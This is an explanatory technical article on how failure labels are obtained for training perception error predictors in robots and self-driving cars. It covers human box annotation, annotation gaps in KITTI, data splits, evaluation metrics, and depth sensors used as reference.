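# Where the Failure Labels for Training Perception Error Predictors Come From

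## What a perception failure predictor learns from

A robot or a self-driving car steers using its perception system, the software that turns camera images, laser scans or radar echoes into estimates of where the road runs and how far away the next car is. A perception failure predictor is a second model that estimates, for each new input, the probability that the perception system, called the base model, has made an error. Researchers also call the predictor an introspection model or a runtime monitor.

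*Introspective Perception* (Daftry, Zeng and colleagues, 2016) describes an early failure predictor for a drone that flew through dense forest with one forward-facing camera. The base model estimated depth from how the image changed as the drone moved. A neural network took the same images and output a score between 0 and 1. When the score passed 0.5, the drone dropped its planned path and shifted up, down or sideways without rotating until the images became reliable again. With the predictor running, the drone covered about 1,000 m on average before the pilot had to step in.

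Engineers can sometimes prove that a controller keeps a vehicle safe, but such proofs tend to assume perfect perception. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) points out that the guarantee no longer holds once a neural network supplies the observations.

Most neural networks attach a confidence value to each answer, but a network can be confident and wrong. *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence* (Corbière, Thome and colleagues, 2019) showed that an image classifier's confidence values for right and wrong answers overlap considerably. *LFA* (Keser and Knoll, 2026), which studies object detectors for driving, gives the poor calibration of such scores as a reason for training a separate predictor. Daftry and colleagues compared their network with the variance that a depth estimator attaches to its own output. Their network ranked images better, and for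 the least accurate of the three depth methods they tried, the variance did hardly better than chance.

A predictor learns from examples, each labeled with whether the base model failed on it. The base model's training labels are not enough on their own because they describe the world (there is a car in this box). A failure label describes one model's answer, so the same photograph can have different failure labels for different detectors. In *Introspective Perception for Mobile Robots*, Rabiee and Biswas (2023) conclude that the predictor needs retraining whenever the base model changes, though they expect fine-tuning to be enough after a small update.

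### Notation, and one parked car

Let x be the sensor input, f(x) the base model's output and y the true state of the world. A function d measures how far the output is from the true state, which gives the error e(x) = d(f(x), y). The output is a failure when the error exceeds a threshold τ, so the true label is z = 1 if e(x) > τ and z = 0 otherwise.

However, nobody has y for a real street, so people use a reference r(x) that stands in for the truth. From it they compute the recorded label z̃, which is 1 if d(f(x), r(x)) > τ. The predictor trains on z̃ and never on z. It outputs a risk score s(x) and raises an alarm when s(x) passes a cutoff.

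Suppose a camera system estimates that a parked car is 23 m away when it is 20 m away, and a lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, provides the reference distance.

| Symbol | Meaning | Parked car |
|---|---|---|
| x | sensor input | a pair of camera images |
| f(x) | output of the base model | 23 m |
| y | true state | 20 m |
| e(x) | error, d(f(x), y) | 23 − 20 = 3 m |
| τ | error threshold | 1 m |
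| z | true label | 1, since 3 > 1 |
| r(x) | reference | 20.1 m |
| z̃ | recorded label | 1, since 2.9 > 1 |

Rabiee and Biswas used the 1 m threshold for a depth network. With τ = 4 m the same estimate would be a success, so the choice of τ determines what the predictor learns to treat as a failure. The label z̃ does not always equal z. If the reference were a second camera misled by the same reflection, and it put the car at 22.6 m, the two estimates would differ by only 0.4 m and z̃ would be 0 for an output that is 3 m off. Such a mismatch is label noise, which biases the predictor. When it occurs because the base model and the reference make the same error, it is called a common-mode failure.

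The absolute difference also discards the sign of the error, which matters on a road. If the base model puts a parked car at 23 m when it begins at 20 m, a vehicle that plans to stop 2 m short of it will aim for 21 m, a metre past where the car begins. Had the model put the car at 17 m, the vehicle would have stopped early. Rabiee and Biswas count a depth that is too large as a false negative and one that is too small as a false positive. *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025) treats only overestimates of more than 0.5 m as unsafe.

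The reference can come from four sources. Human annotators can mark what is in an image, and a program then compares the base model's output with their marks. A better or different sensor can measure the same scene. Daftry and colleagues, for example, mounted a stereo camera beside the drone's single camera. Other frames of the same recording can correct an estimate, because a car that is blurry at 80 m is easy to see a few seconds later. The outcome of the task can also serve as the reference, without any measurement of the scene, as when the driver grabs the wheel or the robot hits a wall.

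None of these is the truth itself, not even the human marks. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) reviewed 600 images from the KITTI driving dataset and found that the original boxes missed 41.5% of the objects.

### What a label attaches to, and its form

One label can cover a single pixel or an entire journey. Rabiee and Biswas labelled every pixel of a depth image in simulation; for a real robot on the ground they labelled small patches of the camera image. The 0.5 m rule for overestimates attaches to an object. Keser and Knoll label whole frames. A frame is a failure if it contains at least one annotated vehicle or person for which the detector has no box of the same class with an IoU of 0.5 or more. (IoU, intersection over union, is the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together.)

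Coarse labels are easy to produce, but they can depend on how many objects are in the frame. Suppose a detector misses each object with probability p, independently of the others, and a frame counts as a failure if it misses any of them. A frame with n objects is then a failure with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 2%, that is 2% with one object and 33% with twenty. A predictor could do well on such labels largely by learning to recognise crowded streets.

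Labels for whole runs can be more misleading. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) examines robots that follow written instructions in a simulated benchmark, where a run ends when the robot succeeds or reaches the step limit. Successful runs took a median of 13 planning steps, and failed runs took 28. Run length alone perfectly separated successes from failures, so any score that summarises a complete run can look excellent but be useless for warning of failure during the run.

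The simplest label is yes or no. A label can also be the size of the error, such as 3 m for the parked car, or another graded quantity. In every frame, Daftry and colleagues checked a fixed set of candidate flight paths for collisions. Their label was the share of paths that the base model correctly classified as free or blocked, with the stereo map as the reference. An error size can later be turned into a yes-or-no label for any threshold τ by a simple comparison, but the size can't be recovered from a yes-or-no label.

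Graded targets may also make better use of scarce failures. Corbière and colleagues trained one predictor on the probability that a classifier gave to the true class and another on whether the classifier was right. They compared the two by average precision, which measures how well a ranking puts the errors first. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the graded version reached 49.94% and the binary one 47.95%. On road scenes the figures were 50.51% and 48.96%, so the gain was small but appeared in both tests.

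Rabiee and Biswas try to predict the distribution of the error. For stereo depth, they divide the error into three bands (too near by more than the threshold, within the threshold, and too far by more than the threshold), and the predictor outputs a probability for each. Each recording provides only one sample from the distribution, such as "too far" for the parked car, so the network learns how often each band occurs from many similar inputs.

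### Failures from fresh data

Failures of a learned base model should be collected on data it was not trained on. The model learns to get most of its training examples right, so they yield few failures. Those that remain are the ones training could not remove, perhaps because the images are very unusual or the annotations are wrong. In use, the model will also fail on ordinary scenes that are new to it. The classifier that Corbière and colleagues trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, was right on 95.56% of its training images and 65.96% of the validation images, so its error rate was nearly eight times as high on the validation images.

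Keser and Knoll follow the usual remedy of fine-tuning the detector on one part of the data, freezing it, and running it on a second part to collect failure labels. They then test the predictor on a third part that neither model has used. On KITTI, with 7,481 annotated images and a 60/20/20 split, this leaves about 1,500 images for training the predictor.

Held-out data can contain few errors, and setting it aside for the predictor can do more harm than good. When Corbière and colleagues held out a tenth of the data for the predictor, its average precision on errors got worse in five of six set-ups. For one classifier of handwritten digits, it fell from 57.34% to 33.41%. It rose only on CIFAR-100, from 73.68% to 73.85%. The number of errors available explains much of this. On CIFAR-100, the classifier makes about 2,000 errors on the 45,000 images it was fitted to and about 1,700 on the 5,000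 held out, so the held-out images provide nearly as many errors, and more typical ones. A digit classifier that is right more than 97% of the time on both parts makes only a handful of errors on the held-out tenth.

Rabiee and Biswas also trained a depth network and its predictor on the same simulated drives, and the predictor still did about as well on new drives as an ensemble of three networks. Held-out data is the right default, provided there is enough of it to contain many failures. If the base model does not learn, like the geometric stereo algorithm on their ground robot, the predictor can train on any recording.

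### Splitting by drive

That ground robot recorded about 120,000 frames over some 1.4 km, or one every 1.2 cm. Randomly splitting such frames into training and test sets leaves nearly every test frame with a near-copy in the training set, recorded a thirtieth of a second earlier or later. The predictor can then score well by reproducing the copy's label.

Neighbouring frames tend to have similar errors as well as similar images, so two of them hold little more information about failure than one. *ERA* (2026), on robots that search for objects using predicted depth, compared the depth errors of two views of the same target from positions 0.18 to 0.5 m apart and found a correlation of 0.87. Averaging two estimates whose errors correlate at ρ multiplies the typical error by √((1 + ρ)/2). At ρ = 0.87 this factor is 0.97, so averaging reduces the typical error by 3%, compared with 29% if the errors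 were independent.

The remedy is to put each drive entirely in either the training set or the held-out set. *FLINT* (2026) divides 49 runs of a vehicle this way, with 85% for training and 15% for validation. Daftry and colleagues had already kept contiguous sequences together. They acknowledged that random sampling would have made the training data more like the test data, but thought the harder split was more realistic for a robot.

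Practitioners still let data leak between splits. Babu, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Data Leakage in Automotive Perception*, interviewed ten engineers at a car maker, one of whom had pooled images from several vehicles and split them 70/30 at random. The team noticed the leakage long before production. Another engineer described a result "too good to be true" as a warning sign. Patil, Jain and Krishnan (2026), in *Beyond the Performance Illusion*, measured the overlap in a set of 10,209 images from 288 drone videos. A random split left many near-duplicates in different subsets, and a split that kept similar images together removed 98.5% of the leakage.

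Splitting data by drive doesn't prevent leakage if the training and test drives cover the same streets. Two widely used driving datasets, nuScenes and Argoverse 2, have this overlap, and *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) cites experiments in which map-building models did significantly worse once the two sets shared no location. The overlap is a flaw when testing a car that will be sold in other cities, but not when testing a delivery robot that will stay on the campus where its training data was collected.

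### Scoring the predictor

Accuracy, the share of frames on which alarm and label agree, is a poor measure when failures are rare. *TRIM* (2026), which monitors a lidar object detector, has a test set of 6,019 frames, of which 918 are failures. The prevalence, the share of samples with a failure label, is 15.25%. A predictor that never raises an alarm is correct on 84.75% of these frames. A predictor that raises an alarm on 80% of the failures and 20% of the successes catches 734 failures and raises 1,020 false alarms, but its accuracy is lower, at 80.0%.

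Recall is the share of failures that trigger an alarm, 80% for this predictor. Precision is the share of alarms that are real failures: 734 out of 1,754, or 42%. With recall R, prevalence π and a false positive rate F (the share of successes that trigger an alarm),

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F).

At a prevalence of 1%, the same R and F give a precision of 3.9%, and about 25 alarms in 26 are false.

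Recall and precision change with the alarm cutoff, so papers usually also report measures that cover all cutoffs. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen success, with ties counted as half. It is 0.5 for a random score and 1 for a perfect one, and it does not depend on the prevalence of failures. Average precision ranks the samples from highest to lowest risk score and sums the precision at each step, weighted by the gain in recall: AP = Σₖ (Rₖ − Rₖ₋₁)Pₖ. A random ranking has an average precision about equal to the prevalence, so average precision means little unless the prevalence is also known.

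*Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, Hogale and Kumar, 2026) reports AUROC and average precision for monitors of a driving planner. One monitor, which scored how unusual the front-camera features were, did no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.500 and an average precision of 0.312 on a kind of failure with a prevalence of 31.37%. Another had to predict planned paths that come within 1 m of a road user, which happens in 12.78% of frames. Its AUROC was 0.705 and its average precision was 0.226, which is lower than the first monitor's but 1.8 times the prevalence. A high AUROC can also make a predictor look better than it is. The digit predictor of Corbière and colleagues had an AUROC of 97.83% but an average precision on errors of only 57.37%.

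A predictor can also score above chance on AUROC by recognizing situations where errors are common, even if it can't tell which cases within those situations will fail. Advani and colleagues found that the driving command alone (turn or go straight) predicted errors in the planned heading with an AUROC of 0.795, because such errors are common in turns. Within sharp turns, every monitor they tried was close to chance. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) describes the same effect for AI agents that fix software. A predictor given only the task description and repository name scored up to 0.616 across all runs, but exactly 0.500 among runs of the same task.

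Finally, drivers experience events, and one event can span many consecutive frames. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) therefore counts alarms per minute of driving. Its best monitor missed about half of the collision episodes when allowed one false alarm every two minutes, and detecting 70.9% to 83.9% of them required allowing one every 30 seconds. One false alarm per hour would be closer to acceptable on the road, but the 50 minutes of validation driving were too short to measure performance at that rate.

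## Human annotation and missed objects in driving images

Driving datasets come with boxes that people have drawn around cars, pedestrians and cyclists. The boxes exist to train and test detectors, but once the base model has run on the same images, they also provide failure labels without further annotation. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2014), in *Predicting Failures of Vision Systems*, turned this into a general method called ALERT. They ran an existing vision system on benchmark images and scored its output on each image against the human labels. Then they trained a second model on half of the images to predict the score from the image alone. For a system that assigns every pixel to a class such as sky or gravel, the score was the share of pixels it got right. The survey *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* (2021) mentions an older evaluator that did the same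 for one program, which estimated human poses. ALERT worked for any system whose accuracy could be measured.

Zhang and colleagues also tried scoring by the share of correct pixels within each class, averaged over the classes. This gives gravel as much weight as sky, even if gravel fills only a corner of the image. Whether to average over classes matters more when the base model is an object detector, because the average can be high even when the detector misses a person.

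### Average precision in a single frame

Researchers usually evaluate object detectors by mean average precision (mAP), normally computed over a whole dataset. A detector outputs boxes, each with a confidence score. For each class, such as pedestrians, a program sorts the boxes by confidence, checks each against the boxes drawn by human annotators, and computes the average precision of the list, as for a ranked list of alarms. The mAP is the mean over all classes.

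Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub (2020), in *Per-frame mAP Prediction for Continuous Performance Monitoring of Object Detection During Deployment*, computed mAP separately for each frame and labeled the worst k% of frames as failures. Their predictor was a small classifier that used summary statistics of the detector's internal activations. On KITTI, it reached an AUROC of 0.902 with a smaller version of the detector and 0.846 with a larger one. On BDD100K, a set of 100,000 images from videos recorded across the United States, it reached 0.820 and 0.795.

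With a percentile rule, k sets the prevalence of failures, so at k = 20 a fifth of the frames are failures however good the detector is. *Introspection of 2D Object Detection using Processed Neural Activation Patterns* (Yatbaz, Dianati and colleagues, 2023) instead counts a frame as a failure when its mAP is below 0.5, so the prevalence depends on the data. This gave about one failure for every ten successes on KITTI and a roughly even split on BDD100K.

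They also merged all object types into two classes, vehicles and people. The table below applies their cut-off to three invented frames. For simplicity, the detector outputs no false boxes, so each class's average precision is the share of its objects that the detector found. The mean excludes any class with no objects in the frame.

| Frame | Vehicles found | People found | mAP | Cut-off of 0.5 | Any miss counts |
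|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Busy junction | 8 of 8 | 2 of 3 | (1 + 0.67) / 2 = 0.83 | success | failure |
| Junction, lone pedestrian | 8 of 8 | 0 of 1 | (1 + 0) / 2 = 0.50 | success | failure |
| Country road | 1 of 3 | none present | 0.33 | failure | failure |

At the busy junction, the detector misses one in three pedestrians and the frame still passes by a wide margin. At the other junction, it misses the only pedestrian, but the frame passes because its score of 0.50 is not below the 0.5 threshold. The country road frame fails, even if the two missed cars are tiny and far away.

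This also happens on real images. In *Run-time Introspection of 2D Object Detection in Automated Driving Systems*, Yatbaz, Dianati and colleagues (2024) show a KITTI street scene in which the detector missed a cyclist. The frame was still labeled a success, although a car that ignored the cyclist might have hit them. In other frames, a single missed object was enough to change the label. They had chosen a cut-off of 0.5 to tolerate errors on small or distant objects. When they raised the cut-off from 0.4 to 0.7, their predictor's AUROC on KITTI fell from 0.950 to 0.638.

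Labels of this kind also depend on how many objects a frame contains. Rahman and colleagues suspected that crowded scenes might cause low mAP, so they tried the number of confident detections as a risk score. On KITTI, its AUROC was 0.128 with the smaller detector and 0.110 with the larger one, compared with 0.5 for a random score. Contrary to their expectation, the frames with low mAP were mostly those with few confident detections.

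Reversing a score turns an AUROC of a into 1 − a, so a rule that raises an alarm when the detector finds few objects would have reached 0.872 and 0.890, compared with 0.902 and 0.846 for the trained predictor. The rule probably works well because a detector that misses objects outputs fewer boxes, and because a single miss greatly lowers the average precision in a frame with only one or two objects. On BDD100K the reversed count would have reached only about 0.63, so there the predictor had learned much more than how to count boxes.

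Per-frame mAP also jumps between frames, which can set off needless alarms. *Online Monitoring of Object Detection Performance During Deployment* (2020), a follow-up by the same group, instead computes mAP over a sliding window of images. This makes the target more stable, but one missed pedestrian affects it even less because the average covers more objects.

### One missed object is enough

Keser and Knoll dropped the average. Their predictor, Layer Feature Attention (LFA), learns from the labels described earlier, which count a held-out frame as a failure if any human-annotated box has no match of the same class at an IoU of 0.5. There are again only two classes, vehicles (car, van, truck, bus) and people (pedestrian, cyclist, rider). The detector is pretrained on COCO, a large set of everyday photographs, and then fine-tuned.

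All three invented frames are failures under this rule, but the rule ignores extra boxes. If the detector reports a car on an empty road, a planner may brake hard unnecessarily, yet the frame counts as a success as long as every annotated object has a match. The false detection would have lowered the frame's mAP.

The IoU threshold is one of several possible choices, and it is stricter than it sounds. If a box has the right size but is shifted sideways by a fraction a of its width, the IoU is (1 − a)/(1 + a), which falls below 0.5 once a exceeds one third. For a distant pedestrian 12 pixels wide, an offset of 5 pixels turns a detection into a miss.

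Failures and successes are rarely equally common, so the training loss multiplies the error on every failure frame by w = (number of successes) / (number of failures). With 900 successes and 100 failures, w = 9, and the two groups carry the same total weight. The weighting changes the meaning of the output. For frames that fail with probability p, the loss is smallest at

s = wp / (wp + 1 − p).

With w = 9, frames that fail one time in ten get a score of 0.5. Ranking measures such as AUROC are unaffected, since a higher p still gives a higher s, but a planner that requires a probability has to convert the score back with p = s / (s + w(1 − s)).

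LFA reads activations from four layers of the detector's network and learns how heavily to weight each one. Keser and Knoll compared it with several predictors, including one that uses only the last layer. They tested two detectors, the widely used Faster R-CNN and the newer, transformer-based DETR. The missed-failure rate is the share of failure frames on which the predictor raised no alarm at its chosen cutoff.

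| Dataset | Detector | AUROC, LFA | AUROC, last layer | Missed failures, LFA | Missed failures, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | DETR | 0.912 | 0.891 | 21.0% | 6.0% |
| KITTI | Faster R-CNN | 0.842 | 0.793 | 19.9% | 19.9% |
| BDD100K | DETR | 0.805 | 0.774 | 13.2% | 33.3% |
| BDD100K | Faster R-CNN | 0.716 | 0.697 | 3.1% | 4.2% |

LFA ranks frames best in all four settings, though by a modest margin. With DETR on KITTI, it misses more than three times as many failures as the simpler predictor at the cutoffs used. Keser and Knoll attribute this to DETR making few errors on KITTI, which leaves few failure frames to learn from.

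The 3.1% in the last row, which looks like the best result in the table, comes with many false alarms. A predictor that catches a share R of the failures and raises alarms on a share F of the successes has an AUROC of at least R(1 − F). With R = 96.9% and an AUROC of 0.716, LFA must have raised alarms on at least 26% of the frames in which the detector had missed nothing.

### Misses in the car's path, now and shortly ahead

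If any missed object counts as a failure, crowded frames fail more often, as the earlier calculation with a 2% miss rate showed. Rahman and colleagues found the reverse on KITTI, where failure meant low mAP. A busy street can therefore count as a likely success under one target and a likely failure under the other, even with the same detector and boxes.

*TRIM* measures the effect using CenterPoint, its base model, which detects objects in lidar scans from nuScenes. That dataset has 1,000 driving scenes of 20 seconds each, in which annotators marked objects twice a second. A risk score that rose as the detector's highest confidence fell did worse than chance at predicting misses, with an AUROC of 0.436. This is probably because failure frames contain more objects, and the highest confidence tends to rise with the number of objects.

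The labels in *TRIM* reduce this dependence on crowding by covering only road users up to 50 m ahead and within 5.5 m to either side of the car's axis. Missing a pedestrian on a far pavement therefore no longer makes the frame a failure. Matching uses distance on the ground instead of overlap, and an annotated object counts as found if the detector places an object of the same class within 3 m of it. This is lenient for pedestrians, because the detector can place one in the wrong lane without a failure being recorded. An object placed 4 m off gets the same label as one the detector misses entirely.

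The predictor takes a short sequence of frames as input. Its AUROC was 0.704, compared with 0.686 for the same predictor with a single frame. When it caught 95% of the failures, it also raised alarms on 75.9% of the successful frames. In the test set, that means about 3,870 false alarms and 870 correct ones, a precision of 18% where 15% of frames are failures. *TRIM* therefore presents the predictor as a lightweight supporting signal, not as an alarm to act on by itself.

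Human boxes can also be used to train a predictor to warn of failures ahead of time. If annotators have marked every frame of a scene, a program can attach the failure label of a later frame to the present one. A version of the predictor that used more layers had an AUROC of 0.692 for the current frame, 0.697 for the frame half a second later, 0.687 at 1.5 seconds and 0.668 at 2.5 seconds. *TRIM* notes that persistent errors may explain part of this result, since an object that the detector misses now will often still be missed half a second later. Measuring real warning time would require scoring only the frames in which the detector is still right and about to go wrong.

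### What annotators leave out

All the labels so far depend on the human boxes being complete and correctly placed. Some of the false alarms that Keser and Knoll show suggest otherwise. In one KITTI frame, the detector found distant vehicles that have no human box, and in another it found a bicycle that the annotators had left out. LFA raised an alarm on both frames, but the recorded label was success.

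Keser and Knoll take these cases as a hint that their predictor can reveal gaps in the annotation. It may, but the examples don't show that the alarms were right. The detector had found the unlabelled objects, so with complete boxes both frames would still have counted as successes unless it had missed something else. Yatbaz and colleagues offer a more cautious reading. They suspect that the activations show an object where the labels have none, and that this interferes with the predictor's training.

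The effect of an annotation error depends on what the detector did with the object. For a frame that is otherwise free of misses, the any-miss rule gives these results:

| Annotation error | Detector | Recorded label | True label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object without a box | finds the object | success | success |
| Object without a box | misses the object | success | failure |
| Box in the wrong place | finds the object | failure | success |
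| Box around nothing | outputs no box there | failure | success |

Missing boxes can therefore only hide failures, while misplaced or spurious boxes can add false ones. When the target is mAP, a missing box also causes an error in the first row, because the program counts the correct detection as a false positive and lowers the score.

How common each error is depends on which objects one expects annotators to mark. The figure of 41.5% missing objects in KITTI, from *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, includes everything visible in the image. KITTI's original annotators worked under a narrower brief. They drew "don't care" regions around some areas and left the objects inside without boxes, and their guidelines covered only objects at least 25 pixels tall. The project behind the figure hired annotators to mark all 7,481 images again and compared the result with the 39,597 original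 boxes:

| Objects counted | Missing boxes | Misplaced boxes |
|---|---|---|
| All visible objects | 22,710 (57.4%) | 7,167 (18.1%) |
| Outside "don't care" regions | 6,650 (16.8%) | 6,698 (16.9%) |
| Outside, and at least 25 pixels tall | 1,865 (4.7%) | 4,517 (11.4%) |
| Outside, and at least 40 pixels tall | 545 (1.4%) | 2,301 (5.8%) |

The percentages are relative to the number of original boxes. A box counts as misplaced if its IoU with the new box is between 0.1 and 0.5. Some of these cases are actually missing objects, such as an unmarked car in a row of parked cars where the neighbouring car has a box.

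For large objects near the camera, misplaced boxes outnumber missing ones by about four to one. Where a box is misplaced, a detector that matched the new box exactly would fail the 0.5 test against the old one. KITTI's label errors therefore seem to hide real detector failures, mostly on small objects, and to create false ones, mostly on large objects. Boxes around nothing are rare. Reviewers rejected 255 of the 849 original boxes with no counterpart in the new set, and those 255 make up 0.6% of all original boxes. The class is wrong for 2.6% of boxes, and merging cars and vans into one class removes some of these errors.

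Annotations of people are less complete than those of cars. In *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025) examined the pedestrians in 1,497 KITTI images, which had 896 original pedestrian boxes. They found 228 pedestrians with no box and 156 with a badly placed one, counting only those at least 25 pixels tall and outside the "don't care" regions. Depending on how strictly they counted, between 18% and 49% of pedestrians had no adequate box. In the later project, the number of labelled seated people in KITTI rose from 222 to 1,030.

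Other driving datasets have fewer missed objects. In 500 images from Cityscapes, a set of European street scenes, reviewers found that the original boxes missed 11.1% of the objects. Bicycles were the main problem, with 59% more of them in the new annotation of those images. Cityscapes annotators sometimes drew a single outline around several bicycles, so some of the "missing" ones had been labeled, but only as part of a group.

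Small and half-hidden objects are also hard to define. Penquitt and colleagues showed every candidate box to at least 11 annotators and recorded how many saw a pedestrian. Counting everything in the image, they found 683 overlooked pedestrians at a probability threshold of 50% and 272 at 80%, so the annotators were unsure about more than half of the 683. Even after three rounds of searching, the new KITTI boxes miss 11.6% of the objects that expert reviewers could see.

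The 1,865 unmarked objects of at least 25 pixels come to about one for every four images. If these objects were spread at random and the detector overlooked half of them, about 12% of all frames would contain a miss that is missing from the failure labels, and the predictor would learn from many of these frames that the scene was safe. The actual share of frames is smaller because unmarked objects cluster in crowded scenes.

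The detector may well overlook more than half of the objects that annotators missed, because it learned from the same annotators. If they left distant cars without boxes, fine-tuning teaches the detector to treat distant cars as background. When both miss the same car, no failure is labeled, which is a common-mode failure of the detector and the human reference. The new KITTI boxes provide some evidence for this. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* reports that three detectors fine-tuned on the original boxes had an mAP of 65% to 79% against those boxes but only about 27% against the new ones. Grounding DINO, which was not fine-tuned on the original boxes, rose from 29.2% to 39.4%. So a detector could find the added objects, and much of the other three detectors' drop seems to come from training on the original boxes.

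### The price of better boxes

Drawing new boxes takes annotation work that reusing existing ones avoids. Penquitt and colleagues measured 44 seconds of work to draw a box around a person. Their most careful annotation combined two ways of drawing, which took 104 seconds per box, with checks by many annotators, which took another 125 seconds per box.

In Keser and Knoll's set-up, all the failure labels have to come from about 1,500 held-out KITTI images. At KITTI's original 5.3 boxes per image and 44 seconds per box, annotating them takes close to 100 hours. Careful annotation, with the 8.5 boxes per image found in the re-annotation, needs about 800 hours if other objects take as long as pedestrians. At the €4.50 an hour earned by the later project's annotators in India, wages would be roughly €440 for the first version and €3,600 for the second.

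The predictor needs failures, but only some of the images contain them. At one failure for every ten successes, the 1,500 images contain about 136 failures, so each failure requires about 43 minutes of simple annotation or almost six hours of careful annotation. A better detector fails less often, so each failure requires even more annotation time.

Having annotators check only the detections that have no human-drawn box can save money, but it misses labelling errors wherever the detector has drawn nothing. On a set with 330 missing or badly placed pedestrian boxes, Penquitt and colleagues found that this method could uncover at most 186 of them with one detector and 260 with another. Quick checks can also add errors. Asking 11 people a single question ("Is this a pedestrian?") took 38 seconds per box and introduced several hundred new errors, and the researchers concluded that low-quality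 relabelling adds more errors than it removes.

Under the any-miss rule, a missing annotation corrupts a failure label only when the base model also missed the object. The base model's own detections cannot lead annotators to these objects, so suggestions for repairing the labels have to come from a different detector, preferably one trained on other data. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* tested such a search with Grounding DINO on KITTI, ranking its unmatched detections by confidence. At the best cutoff, 57% of the suggestions were real annotation errors, and they covered 62% of the errors in the dataset.

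## Depth sensors as the reference on a ground robot and a drone

A robot that carries an extra depth sensor can collect failure labels while it drives. The base model estimates where the obstacles are, the extra sensor measures the same scene, and a program compares the two. No annotator has to look at the images, but the labels contain errors wherever the sensor measures badly.

### Checking the floor twice

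Rabiee and Biswas (2019), in *IVOA*, labelled the errors of a small wheeled robot that used two cameras to detect obstacles. The robot also carried a Kinect, a cheap depth camera that measures distance with infrared light. They steered the robot with a joystick through several buildings and outdoors over asphalt, concrete and tile, in dry and wet conditions. The cameras and the Kinect each recorded 30 frames a second, and a program produced the labels afterwards.

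The base model was a stereo algorithm that tests single points in space. It calculates where a point would appear in the left and right images and compares the two spots. If they match, there is probably an object at that point. The algorithm assumes every obstacle stands on the ground.

For each moment of the recording, the labelling program works as follows:

1. It lays a grid of query points on the ground in front of the robot.
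2. For each point, it runs the stereo algorithm to decide whether the space within 10 cm is free.
3. It repeats the check with the Kinect's measurements.
4. It assigns one of four classes, depending on the two answers.
5. It calculates which pixel of the left image shows the point and cuts out the patch around that pixel.

| Kinect | Stereo | Class |
|---|---|---|
| free | free | true negative |
| free | obstacle | false positive |
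| obstacle | free | false negative |
| obstacle | obstacle | true positive |

The patch and its class form one training example. The two middle rows are failures, so their classes show both that stereo was wrong and in which direction.

This scheme has no explicit error threshold, but the 10 cm radius has a similar effect. Suppose a wall stands 2 m ahead. In the Kinect data, the floor counts as occupied from 1.90 m onwards. If stereo places the wall at 2.05 m, the floor counts as free in the stereo data up to 1.95 m, and any query point between 1.90 and 1.95 m becomes a false negative. An error of 50 cm would make this strip ten times as wide. Small errors therefore create failure labels, but only along the edges of obstacles.

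The 1.4 km of driving gave about 120,000 frames and 6 million patches, or 50 per frame. At 30 frames a second, that is a little over an hour of recording. Rabiee and Biswas split the data into training and test sets by whole driving session.

### What the predictor learned about stereo

The predictor is a convolutional network that takes a 100-by-100-pixel patch from the left camera and outputs a probability for each of the four classes. While the robot drives, a program cuts the image into more than a thousand overlapping patches and runs the network on each. The outputs form a map of where stereo is likely to fail in the image.

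The network also estimates its uncertainty by processing each patch 20 times, each time with a random half of the units in two layers switched off (dropout), and taking the variance of the 20 outputs. On the 70% of test patches with the lowest uncertainty, accuracy averaged over the four classes was above 96%, about six points higher than on all patches. A robot that uses only the predictions for those patches has no usable failure estimate for the other 30%. The averaged accuracy also doesn't show how many alarms are real.

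When the predictor overlooked a failure, it usually still recognised that there was an obstacle. A robot can exploit this, because at run time it knows what stereo found. If stereo finds a spot free, the only classes left are true negative and false negative, so the probability of a missed obstacle becomes

P(miss | stereo finds the spot free) = p_FN / (p_FN + p_TN).

Suppose the network assigns 60% to true positive, 15% to false negative, 20% to true negative and 5% to false positive. The most likely class is a correctly detected obstacle. But if stereo has marked the spot as free, only the two negative classes remain possible, and the probability of a miss is 0.15 / 0.35, or 43%.

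Rabiee and Biswas also grouped the patches with predicted failures by the network's internal representation of them. They found two groups, one with reflections and glare and the other with dark stripes at the foot of walls. The second group may partly result from the method, since the query points lie on the floor and the patches mostly show the lowest part of each obstacle.

They then replaced the base model with another stereo algorithm, which matches every pixel, and retrained the predictor. In one scene, both algorithms detected a reflection on the tiles as a hole in the ground, but only the original one missed a textureless wall. Each predictor correctly predicted the errors of its own base model in that scene.

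### A learned stereo network in simulation

In their 2023 paper, Rabiee and Biswas compare depths instead of free and occupied points. A program converts each Kinect pixel into a point in space, projects the point into the left camera image, and subtracts the Kinect depth from the stereo depth there. This gives the signed error described earlier. (The same paper trains a predictor for visual localization without any depth sensor.)

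They also tested whether the approach works when the base model is a neural network. The stereo network, GA-Net, needs a lot of training data, so they used a driving simulator in which a virtual camera gives the exact depth of every pixel. Unlike labels from a Kinect, these labels had no reference error, so the experiment measures what a predictor learns from perfect labels.

The alternatives to a separate predictor were an ensemble and dropout. The ensemble consisted of three copies of GA-Net, trained from different random starting points. For dropout, a single copy processed each image three times with random units switched off. Both give three depth estimates μ₁, μ₂ and μ₃ per pixel, and their spread indicates how uncertain the depth is:

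σ² = σ₀² + Var(μ₁, μ₂, μ₃).

If the errors follow a normal distribution, the probability of an error above 1 m is 1 − erf(1/(√2 σ)). This is 4.6% for σ = 0.5 m and 32% for σ = 1 m. Fitting the constant σ₀ requires known depths, so these methods need a reference too. When Rabiee and Biswas skipped the fitting, both methods missed many more failures, and dropout raised almost no alarms.

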